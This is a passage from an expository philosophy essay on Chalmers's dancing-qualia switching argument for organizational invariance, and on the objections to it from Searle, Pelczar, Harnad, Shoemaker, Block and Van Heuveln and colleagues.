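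Ganesh (2020), in *No Substitute for Functionalism*, replies that no substitutions exist for a very broad class of functionalist theories. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) extends the dilemma to functionalist theories by replacing a program with the shortest one that computes the same function. If this changes a theory's predictions, there is a mismatch; if it doesn't, the details of the original program never mattered, and the theory is trivial. These results may well be compatible. If a theory's predictions depend only on the function computed, the substitution can't change them, but the theory's defenders must then answer the charge of triviality.

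### Pain that never shows

None of this settles whether a *judgment* could differ while every disposition stayed the same. Hilary Putnam gave the classic case in *Brains and Behavior* (1963), where he argued against the behaviourist idea that being in pain is just being disposed to act in certain ways. His "super-Spartans" have trained themselves never to wince or cry out, though they feel pain and dislike it as much as we do. They will still mention it calmly. Putnam then imagines people who won't even admit to being in pain.

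Two of these people could be at the dentist, one in agony and the other not, and both would sit still and chat about the weather. The one in agony would be thinking "this is unbearable" and the other wouldn't, so they seem to differ in judgment without differing in behaviour.

It is less clear that their dispositions are the same. Someone who hides pain on principle would presumably show it if they stopped believing in the principle, while the person who feels nothing would have no pain to show. To remove this difference, we have to suppose that no argument, drug or change of heart could ever make the first person show pain. Such a creature doesn't seem impossible, but it is no longer much like a person who is choosing to hide pain.

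Even then, something inside the first patient produces the thought and something else stops the patient from expressing it. Suppose the surgeon gives the silicon circuit a similar arrangement by adding one cell that is active whenever the circuit is connected, and another that cancels the first cell's effects before they reach the rest of the brain. The subject's dispositions would stay the same. If the first cell's activity amounted to the judgment "it looks blue now", the subject would have noticed the flip but been unable to say so.

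On the structural reading, this circuit is not an isomorph, because it has two cells with no counterpart in the neural tissue. So the super-Spartans are a problem only if matching dispositions are enough for isomorphism. A single cell is also unlikely to amount to a judgment. When people judge that an apple has changed colour, they can wonder why, compare it with the tablecloth and remember the moment later. For all of that to happen with no outward sign, the circuit would have to contain something close to a second thinker.

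### Below the neuron

The level of neurons may be too coarse to capture every functional difference. A chip that fires whenever its neuron would have fired copies only part of what the neuron does. Neurons also release substances that spread beyond the cells they connect to, including nitric oxide, a gas that passes through cell membranes and affects nearby cells and blood vessels. They respond to hormones and temperature, and they change their own sensitivity and connections. Much of this affects what the brain does later.

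Peter Godfrey-Smith argues in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (2016) that such details may matter to the mind. Molecules in a cell are in constant random motion, and living processes work by biasing that motion. Computers work quite differently, so a computer might share a brain's functional profile only when we describe both coarsely. Rosa Cao reaches a similar conclusion from functionalism's own premise in *Multiple Realizability and the Spirit of Functionalism* (2022). If what matters is everything a part does, then the more functions neurons turn out to have, the fewer materials can perform them all. According to Pelczar, Block thinks biology contributes something to the mind that isn't functional, whereas Cao thinks the contribution is functional but only biology can make it.

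Chalmers can repeat that chips that fail to duplicate neurons are irrelevant to organizational invariance. He adds that if glial cells, the brain's other main cell type, play a part, they count as components that the surgeon must also replace.

This protects the principle but narrows it, because every detail added to the required organization reduces the number of systems that could share it. If only another living brain could be an isomorph of a brain, the surgeon would have no silicon circuit to switch to, and the principle would imply little more than that similar brains have similar experiences, which Chalmers's opponents already believe.

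The grain clause lets Chalmers leave out any molecular detail that makes no difference to behavioural dispositions, so a chip needn't copy a neuron's chemistry if something else can do the same work. But an opponent can ask why behaviour should decide which details to leave out, since experience might depend on a detail he omits.

### Are inputs and outputs enough?

Pelczar, at the other extreme, defends the dispositional reading or something very close to it. He considers only the neurons that receive signals from the body and those that send signals to it. The brain's perimetric properties, as he calls them, are the states of these neurons over time and the way the states of the sending neurons depend on those of the receiving neurons. In his view, our beliefs and desires are perimetric properties, and the laws of nature guarantee that brains with the same perimetric properties have the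 same experiences. Blockhead would then have a mind just like ours. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) takes the opposite view, that matching inputs and outputs at a system's boundary is not sufficient.

Pelczar has two main arguments about belief. The first is that beliefs are whatever is primarily responsible for the behaviour we take as evidence of them, which he thinks is the brain's input-output properties. The second is that natural selection shaped brains for their effects on behaviour, and favoured one kind of internal wiring over another mainly for the input-output properties it supported. He acknowledges that an opponent can resist both arguments by identifying beliefs with the wiring that produces those properties, so he asks why the wiring should matter. He argues that Blockhead's wastefulness gives no reason to think it does, since a brain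 that used more energy than ours could still think. He says the same of the fact that all Blockhead's responses exist in advance, because a demon might have written down all of a person's possible responses before the person was born, and even used the notes to move the person's brain from each state to the next, without depriving the person of a mind.

These replies are good, but they don't remove the most natural reason for caring about the wiring. We ordinarily think that one belief can contribute to many different actions, and a lasting internal state in a brain could do that. The workbook contains only a long list of responses that fit the belief. Pelczar can say that the belief is the pattern in the list, but an opponent will answer that the belief was supposed to explain that pattern.

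Pelczar adapts the dancing qualia argument to extend his view to experience. Blocky is physically just like you except that a workbook does the job of his visual cortex. Suppose a switch replaces the workbook with your visual cortex. This doesn't alter the perimetric properties of Blocky's brain, so on Pelczar's view Blocky still believes that his visual experience is steady. Pelczar thinks that a sane and sober subject could not be wrong about such a dramatic change, so Blocky's experience must have stayed the same. Since he now has a brain just like yours, his experience must have been like yours all along.

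Pelczar concludes from this that *any* two brains with the same perimetric properties have the same experiences, including a brain that is all workbook. That is a large step from Blocky's case, where the rest of the brain is still made of neurons, which receive the same signals after the flip as before. If those neurons produce his judgments, that is reason enough to think his judgments stay the same, without identifying beliefs with perimetric properties. As the workbook takes over more of the brain, it eventually replaces those neurons too, and the claim that his judgments stay the same then depends entirely on Pelczar's theory of belief.

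Pelczar tests that theory with a case he calls deep brain double-switching. Suppose part of your brain is in one state when you believe something and in another when you believe the opposite. A surgeon switches it to the other state and at the same moment alters its connections so that the change affects nothing else. Pelczar denies that your belief has changed. Similarly, turning a rod may spin a magnet and so produce an electric field, but it won't once the rod has come loose. He allows, for the sake of argument, that introspection might lead you to think your belief had changed, but suggests that you would be misreading the disconnected part, just as a dashboard gauge gives a driver a false reading once its sensor has come off the engine.

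Pelczar can't make that concession without contradicting his theory. If introspection gave you a new, mistaken belief about what you believe, your beliefs would have changed while every perimetric property stayed the same, which his theory rules out.

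## Could the subject notice inwardly and be unable to say so?

Searle, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), describes a patient who is slowly going blind. Doctors put silicon chips into his visual cortex, and into more and more of his brain as it deteriorates. In one version, the chips restore everything. In another, the patient's conscious experience shrinks while his behaviour stays the same. The doctors hold up a red object and ask him what he sees. He wants to cry out "I'm going totally blind", but he hears his own voice, which he no longer controls, say that he sees something red.

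If this could happen when the surgeon flips Chalmers's switch, the subject would see the apple turn blue and know that it had, but be unable to stop their own voice from saying "still red". Someone who rejects organizational invariance could then accept the noticing principle, because the subject would have noticed the change.

Searle asks readers to imagine the case from the inside and expects them to find it conceivable. He concludes that consciousness and behaviour could each exist without the other. He also imagines a patient who becomes paralysed while his mental life stays intact. Some people with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease, really are fully conscious but unable to move. Searle doesn't expect anyone to perform these operations, because he thinks it absurd to suppose that silicon could duplicate everything neurons do. The dispute about the switch is over what the laws of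 nature allow, whereas his cases concern what we can conceive without contradiction.

### Chalmers's "no room" reply

Chalmers answers Searle directly, and his answer has several steps:

1. The patient is supposed to have new beliefs, such as "I can't see anything", together with amazement and a desire to cry out.
2. A new belief must correspond to some difference in how the person works. The difference may not reach behaviour, but it has to be in some process.
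3. The remaining neurons are doing just what they did before, when they supported the patient's ordinary beliefs.
4. The chips are doing what the missing neurons did, and Searle surely doesn't mean that the chips themselves support the new beliefs.
5. Nothing in the patient therefore corresponds to the new beliefs, so he doesn't have them.

There is "no room" in the system for them, as Chalmers puts it.

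Step 3 is true of a functional isomorph, but Searle's patient may not be one. Searle stipulates only that the chips duplicate the input-output functions of the nervous system. They could do that by taking over the connections to the mouth and producing suitable sentences, while the surviving neurons, now cut off from the muscles, did something quite different from before. The patient could then easily be horrified, but his functional organization would have changed even though his behaviour had not, so he would not be a counterexample to organizational invariance. His case would bear on the switch only if his surviving neurons fired exactly as they would in a contented person with good eyesight, and it is much harder to imagine that such a patient is horrified.

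The paralysed patients are irrelevant for a similar reason. In *Consciousness & the Philosophers*, a review of Chalmers's *The Conscious Mind*, Searle (1997) cites them as people who are conscious although their functional organization is wrong. In an exchange of letters about the review, *Consciousness and the Philosophers* (Chalmers and Searle 1997), Searle added that the patients have the same organization as unconscious people, since their bodies do the same things. In a further reply, Chalmers points out that this confuses organization with behaviour, because a great deal goes on in the head of a terrified, paralysed person that doesn't go on in an unconscious person's.

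In the switching case, the silicon circuit does what the neural one would have done and the rest of the brain works as before, so neither can form a belief it wouldn't have formed without the switch. The neural circuit's outputs no longer go anywhere, but it still receives its usual inputs, none of which carries any sign of the disconnection, so it too does what it would have done anyway. Dennett's narrator, who listens to his own voice, is in a different position because his brain had drifted out of step with its duplicate and was a whole brain rather than a patch of visual cortex.

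### What the reply assumes about belief

Chalmers's claim that there is "no room" for a new belief is a little too strong, because the flip makes a physical difference, with silicon now doing what neurons did. Someone could accept that beliefs never change unless something physical changes, and still hold that the subject acquires a new belief at the flip. To rule this out, Chalmers needs the stronger principle that beliefs never change unless the system's functioning changes. An opponent who thinks experience depends on the substrate can ask why belief shouldn't depend on it too.

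Chalmers replies that it would be wildly arbitrary for experience to depend on material in this way. In his version, the subject is enjoying a basketball game. A law of nature would have to connect the same organization with pleasure at the bright uniforms when it is realized in neurons and with dismay when it is realized in silicon. He grants that a change of material might just conceivably turn a few experiences from red to blue, but a change from enjoying the game to feeling trapped in "a bad horror movie" seems to him far greater.

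This reply works well against Searle's patient because the patient's thoughts are supposed to lead to one another. He is amazed, so he wonders what has happened; he tries to shout, finds that he can't, and becomes more frightened. If processes in his brain produce this sequence, they differ from the ones in a contented person. Otherwise, his thoughts follow one another without anything in his brain causing them to, which would require what Chalmers calls a disembodied mind.

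The charge of arbitrariness is weaker against a single simple thought such as "it looks blue now". An opponent could propose that people's judgments about their present experience are generally correct, so if silicon gives the subject a blue experience, the subject judges that it is blue. This rule isn't arbitrary. It isn't specific to silicon or neurons, and it is close to what Chalmers believes about rational people.

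Two sorts of philosopher may reject Chalmers's assumption about belief. He mentions dualists "of a very strong variety", who think that beliefs belong to an immaterial mind and need not correspond to anything in the brain. (Chalmers is a dualist himself, but only about the felt quality of experience.) Searle objects on biological grounds. He thinks that only a system capable of consciousness has any psychology, so functional organization cannot give a system beliefs unless the system can also produce consciousness.

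In the exchange of letters, Searle adds that Chalmers begs the question. When Chalmers finds it implausible that massive changes in experience could go unnoticed, Searle takes him to mean by "notice" only the noticing behaviour of a non-conscious organization. On that reading, Chalmers's argument assumes that conscious and functional noticing always go together, which is what it was supposed to prove. But the "no room" reply doesn't depend on a functional definition of noticing. It starts with amazement in Searle's conscious sense, and the question is then what in the patient could be sustaining it.

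### Harnad's furnace

Harnad (2012), in *The Causal Topography of Cognition*, allows for a private kind of noticing that doesn't require a train of thought the subject can't express. He compares feeling to heat. However accurately a computer simulates a furnace, the simulation won't warm a house, because heating depends on physical dynamics, not on the program. Harnad thinks feeling may be a dynamical property too. Unlike the warmth of a house, though, feeling can be checked only by the person who has it.

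Suppose a switch moves a person from a feeling circuit to an unfeeling computational one. Nobody else could detect the change, and the person couldn't report it, but only because Chalmers has stipulated that the two circuits produce the same outputs. The person would say "I am feeling" in both states, though it would be true only in the feeling one. In Harnad's view, the thought experiment's result is built into its premise, which stops the subject from doing anything that would settle the matter.

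Chalmers had anticipated something like this in his work on computation. He thought that noticing should be defined functionally, and that if it weren't, noticing the switch would be "a thin event indeed", because it couldn't change any processing and the subject couldn't even mention it. Harnad objects that the difference between feeling and not feeling might be as great as that between day and night, even if it doesn't affect what the person does. He also argues that noticing feels like something, so we can't assume it is purely functional. His objection would hold if feeling depended on some physical property that computation alone lacks, even if neurons weren't the only things that could feel. He doesn't claim that unfeeling duplicates of people are really possible, only that we can't rule them out by adopting a premise.

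Harnad is right that the subject's silence doesn't show whether it noticed the switch. But his main example, a switch between feeling and no feeling at all, is an odd choice, because while feeling is absent there is no one to notice its absence. Chalmers allows that when "all is dark inside", a system might reasonably be wrong about its experience, because in a sense nobody is being wrong.

A switch from red to blue is a better test, because the subject is awake and looking at the apple throughout. Suppose the switch brings a feeling of noticing, a sort of inner jolt. The subject wouldn't go on to think "what was that?", unless thoughts too can come and go without any change in what the brain is doing. So the subject would feel the jolt without having any thought about it. That might count as experiencing a change, but not as judging that one has happened, and the switching argument is strongest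 if "noticing" means judging.

The comparison with heat also raises a problem for Harnad. Heat affects its surroundings, which is why the surgeon had to keep the chip from warming the neurons near it. Feeling, as Harnad describes it, seems to have no such effects. He says it appears causally superfluous in any explanation of what people can do, unless dualism is true and feeling is an independent force like gravitation. If feeling is superfluous in this way, it could vary without changing anything the subject does, but it is hard to see how the subject alone could tell.

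### When the experience is part of the judgment

So far we have treated the subject's judgment as separate from the experience it is about. Chalmers later came to think that some judgments about experience are partly made up of the experience itself, which gives the opponent a more serious way to connect the two.

*The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief* (Chalmers 2003) starts from Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a neuroscientist who knows every relevant physical fact about colour vision but has only ever seen in black and white. When Mary first sees a tomato, she learns what it is like to see red. Chalmers asks what concept she uses to think about this, and distinguishes four ways of thinking about the quality of a colour experience. These give different results when we apply them to the switch. Suppose the subject looks at the apple just after the flip to silicon and thinks "I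 am having that quality".

| Concept | What it picks out | The thought just after the flip |
|---|---|---|
| Community concept | The quality that red things typically cause in people in my community | False |
| Individual concept | The quality that red things typically cause in me | False, at least while the change is recent |
| Demonstrative concept | This quality, whatever it happens to be | True, as it would be of any quality |
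| Pure concept | The quality itself, understood as the quality it is | True, but now about blue instead of red |

Mary could have had the community and individual concepts in her black-and-white room, since they identify the quality only by what causes it. The demonstrative concept can't be what she gains either. Chalmers compares her with Jack, who is about to be shown a friend's favourite shape. On seeing it, Jack can think "this shape is a circle", which is more informative than "this shape is this shape". Mary likewise learns that this quality is *such-and-such*, where "such-and-such" expresses a pure concept.

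In the clearest cases, a person forms a pure concept by attending to an experience and making its quality part of the concept. If the quality had been different and everything else the same, the concept's content would have been different to match. Chalmers calls a concept formed this way a direct phenomenal concept.

He imagines Inverted Mary, who is physically and functionally just like Mary but has green experiences where Mary has red ones. The two women learn different things when they first see a tomato. Mary's new belief rules out the possibility that tomatoes give her green experiences, while Inverted Mary's rules out the possibility that they give her red ones. So the two women have different beliefs even though they function in exactly the same way.

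Mary and Inverted Mary each grasp the very quality they are thinking about, yet they are still functional twins. Their case is unlike the familiar ones in which beliefs differ because the surroundings do. In Hilary Putnam's story of Twin Earth, Oscar and his twin both talk about "water", but the liquid around the twin has a different chemical composition. Their words refer to different liquids, though each man thinks of his roughly as the clear liquid in the local lakes. If they learned enough chemistry to tell the liquids apart, they would stop being functional twins.

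Chalmers claims only that Inverted Mary is conceivable, not that the laws of nature allow her to exist, so he can keep the principle of organizational invariance. But in the switching argument, we suppose that the laws do allow such differences, in order to refute that supposition. His account of concepts then applies to the subject. When the subject attends to the apple after the flip and thinks "I am having *this*", the thought has a new content, although the brain functions as it did before. There is therefore room for a new belief of this kind, because the experience itself provides its content. This also explains the opponent's modest rule that judgments about present experience are generally correct.

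A subject can have a correct belief about red before the flip and a correct belief about blue after it without believing that anything has changed. In that case, they haven't noticed the change. Similarly, a passenger might judge "this is Bristol", fall asleep on the train, and later wake and judge "this is London". Both judgments are correct, but if the passenger never connects them, they haven't noticed that they have travelled.

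It helps to separate the form of a judgment from the qualities it is about. "This is the same as before" and "this is different from before" have different forms, and the form determines what the subject does with the judgment. Someone who judges that the colour is different may be surprised, look again or wonder about the lighting. These are matters of functioning, so the flip leaves them alone. If the subject would have judged "the same as before" without the flip, they make a judgment of that form with it as well. Chalmers's account allows the flip to put blue in place of red in the judgment. It gives us no reason to think that the flip turns "same" into "different". (Whether blue also takes the place of the remembered red depends on how memory works.)

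The blog Vacchablogga proposes a similar repair. It points out that we can't just assume that functional states determine *all* our judgments about experience. If some of these judgments have experiences as parts, we would be assuming the conclusion, that functional states determine those experiences. But the replacement arguments need only the weaker premise that functional states determine our judgments about whether our experiences have *changed*.

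An opponent might reply that the flip produces an inner jolt, an experience of change, and that the subject, who is already attending to how things feel, forms a direct concept of it. Then "I am having this" would be a thought about a jolt, and very nearly the judgment that something had happened. But Chalmers claims only that the content of a direct concept follows the quality across a wide range of *nearby* cases. Red and blue seem near enough, because a person uses concepts of either in much the same way. Someone who has a thought about a jolt, however, normally wonders what caused it. A thought that left the subject exactly as calm as the thought that nothing was happening would hardly count as a thought about a jolt.

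The 2003 account gives the opponent a partial reply to Chalmers's 1995 complaint that, if the subject could not notice the dancing, consciousness and cognition would be connected "by only the most slender of threads". If the subject can form direct concepts, the connection is stronger than that. At every moment the subject has a correct belief about how the apple looks, and is mistaken only about whether it looked different earlier. That mistake would still be a striking failure in a rational person.

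### Shoemaker and Block on knowing one's own qualia

Sydney Shoemaker's *Functionalism and Qualia* (1975), which predates the switch, considers whether a state could have all the causes and effects of pain without feeling like anything. One normal effect of pain is the belief that one is in pain, so a person in the imitation state would hold that belief while feeling nothing. Shoemaker thought that we can know a feeling by introspection only if its presence makes a difference to what we believe. He concluded that if such imitations were possible, nobody could know by introspection that their own states feel like anything. Since people plainly do know this, he argued, the imitations are impossible.

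Ned Block replied in *Are Absent Qualia Impossible?* (1980) that even if an unfeeling state could produce the belief in some other creature, the feeling may still produce it in us. Water drives a water clock even if an electric clock can move its hands in the same way. Similarly, Searle could still be right that he judges he is in pain because he is in pain, although the same words from an unfeeling duplicate would need some other explanation.

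Block seems to be right about causes, but the switching case makes the question about knowledge harder. If a kitchen alarm responds to both smoke and steam, smoke really does set it off on the day of a fire, but when smoke and steam keep alternating, nobody can tell from the sound which one is in the kitchen. The subject of the switching experiment is in a similar position, since they say "still red" whichever experience is present. Block's reply doesn't give that subject a way to notice the change, but it does let the opponent argue that a failure of self-knowledge in someone with two alternating circuits need not extend to people whose experiences have only ever had one kind of cause.

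Shoemaker rejected absent qualia but accepted that qualia could be inverted, so that two people could share a functional organization and still differ in the qualities of their colour experiences. In his view, function does fix how a person's own experiences resemble and differ from one another. Part of what it means for two of your experiences to differ in quality is that they tend to make you believe that the things you are looking at differ.

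The switch supposedly makes two of one person's experiences differ, but without any tendency to make that person believe they differ. By Shoemaker's standard, this shouldn't count as a difference in quality. That is awkward for him, because Chalmers derives dancing qualia from an ordinary inversion between two people. Anyone who accepts the inversion, as Shoemaker does, but rejects dancing qualia has to find a fault in that derivation, perhaps in the claim that the subject after the switch has the same experience as Bill, the near-duplicate with the silicon circuit.

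In *Self-Knowledge and "Inner Sense"* (1994), Shoemaker gave a more general reason for denying that experience and belief are independent. He argued that no rational person could be self-blind, which would mean being in pain and understanding what pain is, but having no inward way of telling that one is in pain. Self-blindness would be possible if introspection were a kind of looking, as we tend to think, because a tree can exist even if nobody is able to see it. But Shoemaker thought that for a rational person with the concept of pain, being in pain includes being disposed to believe that one is in pain.

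If the same is true of a change from red to blue, that explains why the noticing principle holds. But the explanation assumes that experience by its nature tends to cause beliefs, and Chalmers's opponents deny that experience has a functional nature of that sort. Chalmers doesn't rely on it either. He mentions the idea that qualia are by their nature such that subjects can notice differences between them, and says that it would be controversial.

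Shoemaker's view and Chalmers's later view both tie belief closely to experience, but only Shoemaker's supports the noticing principle. Shoemaker holds that a rational subject's experience can't change significantly unless the subject is also disposed to believe that it has changed. In Chalmers's account, a direct belief takes its content from the experience, so its content can change while the subject's functioning stays the same.

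### Experience without access

Block later introduced a distinction that lets an opponent describe the switching case without assuming a hidden belief. *On a Confusion about a Function of Consciousness* (1995) separates two meanings of "conscious". A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, and access-conscious if its content is available for reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech.

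Having an experience and being able to use it in thought and speech normally go together, but Block argued that either could occur without the other. You might be deep in conversation and suddenly realize that a pneumatic drill has been running outside for some time. Block suggested that you were hearing it all along, so you had the experience before you had full access to it. He also imagined the reverse case, based on blindsight. People with this condition have damage to the visual cortex but can make good guesses about things they say they can't see. A "superblindsighter" would learn to prompt these guesses without help. The knowledge that there is an X on the left would come to mind, ready for use in thought and speech, without any visual experience.

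Access consciousness depends only on function, so the flip doesn't change it. The opponent can therefore say that the flip changes only the subject's phenomenal consciousness. The drill example makes this sound less strange, but some philosophers would say that you didn't consciously hear the drill before noon, or that you already had access to the noise and hadn't used it.

Even if Block is right about the drill, that case only partly resembles the switch. You missed the noise because you were attending to something else, and you noticed it as soon as your attention moved. The subject of the switching experiment is already staring at the apple, and attending harder won't help. Chalmers considers whether inversions might occur only at the unattended edges of the visual field, where nobody would expect to notice them. He finds this idea unattractive, since a colour would presumably have to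 flip back whenever the person looked at it directly.

The distinction also doesn't show that a subject could be in the position of Searle's patient. He knows that he is going blind, reasons about it and wants to tell the doctors, so he has access to the change in every way except through speech. An isomorph could not have gained that access at the flip. If the apple does turn blue for a subject whose change is only phenomenal, they aren't struggling to tell anyone, because it hasn't occurred to them that anything has happened.

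## Would the subject remember the earlier experience as different?

To judge that an apple has changed colour, you have to compare how it looks now with how you remember it looking. If the switch changed the subject's memory of the apple along with its current look, the two would still match, and the subject would have no reason to suspect anything.

Van Heuveln and colleagues base their objection to Chalmers on this possibility. They agree with him that it would be very implausible for colours to dance before Bob's eyes without Bob reporting any change, but they deny that the switch makes colours dance before anyone's eyes.

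### A change of experience and an experience of change

Flipping the switch from CarboBob, who sees red, to SiliBob, who sees blue, changes the experience, but perhaps nobody experiences the change. Van Heuveln and colleagues call the open issue the Crucial Question: "If we flip the switch, does the newly connected system experience any change?" Chalmers needs the answer to be yes, and they think he has just assumed that it is.

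They ask about a system rather than about Bob because CarboBob and SiliBob are two individuals if identity depends on material, but one if it depends on organization.

They suspect that Chalmers overlooked the gap because of how he tells the story. He describes the colours as dancing before the system's "inner eye", and tells readers that they "use" one visual cortex or the other. This wording suggests a viewer in the rest of the brain who looks at a red picture in the cortex and then a blue one. Philosophers call this imaginary viewer a homunculus. The rest of Bob's brain can't be this viewer, because without a visual cortex it doesn't have Bob's ability to see.

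This is a fair complaint about the wording, but Chalmers doesn't need an inner viewer. He infers that the subject sees blue after the flip because the subject is then physically like Bill, who sees blue, and the whole person does the seeing. Similarly, we can say that a drinker felt tense before a glass of wine and relaxed after it without imagining a homunculus who felt both. Chalmers does need the same subject to have both colour experiences and be able to relate one to the other.

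### A memory rebuilt by the circuit in use

Van Heuveln and colleagues then argue that the answer to their question is no, though they allow that a reader might accept the gap and reject this further claim. They start from the plausible idea that a system can experience a change in how things look only by remembering how they looked before.

Chalmers holds that experiences are not physical states, and that laws of nature connect them with physical states. On this view, a brain can store only physical traces of an experience, and something has to turn those traces back into an experience. Chalmers therefore can't take literally the idea of a "visual qualia databank", a store of past experiences from which SiliBob could retrieve the red that CarboBob saw, compare it with the present blue, and notice the difference.

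On their alternative, we remember how something looked by reactivating some of the mechanisms that produced the original experience. In Bob's case, those mechanisms belong to the circuit that the surgeon swaps. If the silicon circuit makes the apple in front of him look blue, it presumably makes a remembered apple look blue too. SiliBob's memory has the same functional organization as CarboBob's, so he remembers looking at an apple, but he remembers it as blue.

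Suppose Bob watches the apple for four seconds. The surgeon flips the switch to silicon at the end of the first second and back to neurons at the end of the third.

| Second | Circuit in use | How the apple looks | How it looked a second earlier | How Bob remembers that earlier look | Bob's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | neural | red | red | red | "the same" |
| 2 | silicon | blue | red | blue | "the same" |
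| 3 | silicon | blue | blue | blue | "the same" |
| 4 | neural | red | blue | red | "the same" |

In second 2, Bob misremembers second 1. In second 3, he remembers second 2 correctly but still misremembers second 1. In second 4, he remembers second 1 correctly but misremembers second 3. He never sees a red apple while remembering a blue one, or the reverse.

Whether the subject would remember the earlier experience as different depends on which parts of the brain recall it. Suppose that recalling a colour relies on tissue outside the swapped circuit. SiliBob would then see a blue apple and remember a red one. Since his functional organization hasn't changed, he would still judge that they looked the same, even though he was experiencing both colours. This is a good example of the breakdown between experience and judgment that Chalmers finds incredible. Van Heuveln and colleagues may be right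 about how people recall colours, but they claim only that recollection uses *some* of the mechanisms of seeing. If the brain has a small circuit that affects present colours and not remembered ones, the surgeon can choose to swap that circuit.

The surgeon can also set up a comparison that doesn't rely on memory. The right side of the visual cortex handles the left half of what we see, and the left side handles the right half. Suppose the surgeon installs silicon on one side only, and the subject looks at the middle of a large red poster. If neurons produce an experience of red and silicon produces one of blue, half of the poster looks red and the other half looks blue at the same time, yet the subject judges the whole poster to be one colour.

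An opponent could extend the objection by saying that two experiences can differ without the subject experiencing the difference. That is harder to believe here, because a single system sees both colours at once, and it isn't clear how one visual experience could be half red and half blue without including the contrast. A more promising reply is that the colour of each half depends on both sides of the cortex working together, so replacing one side wouldn't make half of the poster look blue. The opponent would then have to explain what replacing one side would do.

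### Replacing all of Bob

Van Heuveln and colleagues give a second argument, meant to remove any temptation to imagine a homunculus. In it, each time the switch moves, a machine instantly copies Bob's whole brain into the other material and destroys the old one, so no part of the old brain remains to compare the colours. The new silicon brain could have come into existence even if there had never been a neural one, so CarboBob's past experiences can't affect what SiliBob experiences now.

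They then imagine the machine replacing Bob's entire body. If the machine had instead created SiliBob where there had never been a CarboBob, SiliBob wouldn't exclaim that he had just become conscious. They argue that even if the replacement changed Bob's experience, SiliBob could experience the change only if he had access to CarboBob's experiences, which he doesn't.

They think the original switch should give the same result, because the idle cortex has no effect on the system in use. Since the visual cortex is at least partly responsible for Bob's visual experiences, replacing it is enough to change how things look.

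Their third argument combines the other two:

1. Any experience of change that SiliBob has must go with a present physical state of SiliBob.
2. His present physical state is the same as it would have been if the silicon cortex had been in use all along.
3. If it had been in use all along, he would not experience a change.
4. So he does not experience a change after the flip either.

The argument is consistent with people experiencing changes. When a lamp turns from red to blue, your brain is in a different state from that of someone who has been looking at blue light all along. Your visual cells are still adjusting and the red light has left traces in your memory, whereas switching between the circuits leaves no such traces.

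That is also Chalmers's reason for thinking that the subject can't notice the flip. It was premise 4 in the earlier statement of his argument. So the third argument supports one of his premises, and he can accept most of it.

Whether the objection shows that Chalmers's argument is invalid depends on which result we count as absurd. If the absurd result is that someone *experiences a change* without noticing it, Chalmers hasn't derived it, and the charge of equivocation is correct. But the noticing principle, as he words it, covers changes in experience whether or not the subject experiences the transition. A subject whose experience changes from red to blue, and who can't notice, therefore violates the principle. The derivation is complete as long as there is one subject throughout.

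The point about memory is better understood as a reason to doubt the noticing principle, because it lets the opponent explain why a rational subject might fail to notice. Bob is right about how the apple looks now and that this matches what he remembers. His only mistake is about the past, and rational people do have false memories.

Chalmers compares taking dancing qualia seriously to believing that the world might have begun five minutes ago. The comparison suits this version of the story, since in both cases our memories fit the present perfectly but are false. We don't usually worry about the five-minute world because we have no reason to believe in it. The opponent can at least explain Bob's false memories, if we accept a law on which silicon and neurons produce different colour experiences. But such a law would still make people's memories of what they saw a second ago depend on what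 their brains are made of, in a way that no amount of care could correct.

### Is it still the same person?

Chalmers would agree that someone whose whole brain had just been replaced might notice nothing, because a new person would have no earlier experience to compare with the present one. His argument needs a swap large enough to change the colour the subject experiences when looking at the apple, but small enough that the subject remains the same person. He therefore never swaps as much as half of the brain.

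Van Heuveln and colleagues would reply that the size of the swap doesn't matter, because SiliBob's experience depends on his physical state, whatever we decide to call him. But they offer only two standards for being the same individual, and neither is much like the one we ordinarily use. One requires the same material, so a patient who received a small brain implant would become someone else. The other requires only the same organization, so an exact duplicate in the next room would also be Bob. We usually say that a person survives a limited change to the brain if most of it keeps working, and by that standard Bob survives the replacement of a small part of his visual cortex.

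So Chalmers has good reason to speak of one person, but this isn't enough to show that the person would notice the switch. Someone with severe amnesia may see a red room in the morning and a blue one in the afternoon, and be unable to say that the rooms differed. The same person had both experiences but can't compare them. Personal identity only rules out one explanation for not noticing, which is that the subject wasn't the one who saw red.

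The argument also doesn't extend from one person to another. In *On an Argument for Functional Invariance* (2008), Michael Pelczar rejected a group of arguments for the principle that beings with the same functional organization have the same quality of experience. He thought they established at most the weaker principle that two stages in one conscious being's life have the same quality of experience if they have the same functional organization.

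The weaker principle could be true without the stronger one. Suppose Ann and Ben have brains with the same organization, but Ann sees tomatoes as red and Ben sees them as blue. Suppose also that each will always see them that way, whatever their brain is made of, as long as its organization stays the same. A surgeon could then flip Ann's switch repeatedly without changing the colours she sees, but she and Ben would still be functional isomorphs with different experiences.

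Chalmers excludes private palettes by assuming that physical duplicates have the same experiences, so after the flip the subject must see whatever Bill sees. If we add this assumption to the weaker principle, we can infer what Bill sees from what the subject sees. The subject keeps seeing red through the flip and is now a physical duplicate of Bill, so Bill sees red too.

Pelczar reasons the same way in his later argument about Blocky, whose workbook is replaced by your visual cortex. To conclude that Blocky's experience was like yours from the start, he has to assume that physically indistinguishable brains have indistinguishable experiences. He calls this assumption plausible. Without it, the argument could only compare experiences within one subject's life.

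An opponent who believes in private palettes has to reject that assumption. What a person experiences would then have to depend on something besides the present state of the brain, such as the person's history or who the person is. Chalmers calls dependence on history a "nonlocal" effect, because a distant past event would affect present experience without leaving any trace in the brain. Private palettes are a lot to accept in order to keep inverted qualia, and most people who think that the brain's material matters wouldn't want to accept them, because on their view two brains of the same material and organization should give the same experiences.

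### Waking up to red grass

Other thought experiments also invert colours within a single life, but in the familiar ones the person notices the change. For example, you wake up one morning and the grass looks red and the sky yellow. Nobody else sees anything unusual, so you conclude that something has happened to you. Sydney Shoemaker discusses this kind of inversion in *The Inverted Spectrum* (1982), and several other philosophers had independently thought of it since the 1960s.

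The case of overnight inversion made the idea of inverted qualia more respectable, because you would have evidence of the change, whereas nobody could tell if your colours had been inverted since birth. The case also suggests that two people's colours could differ. If yours changed overnight and your neighbour's didn't, yours must have differed from your neighbour's either yesterday or today.

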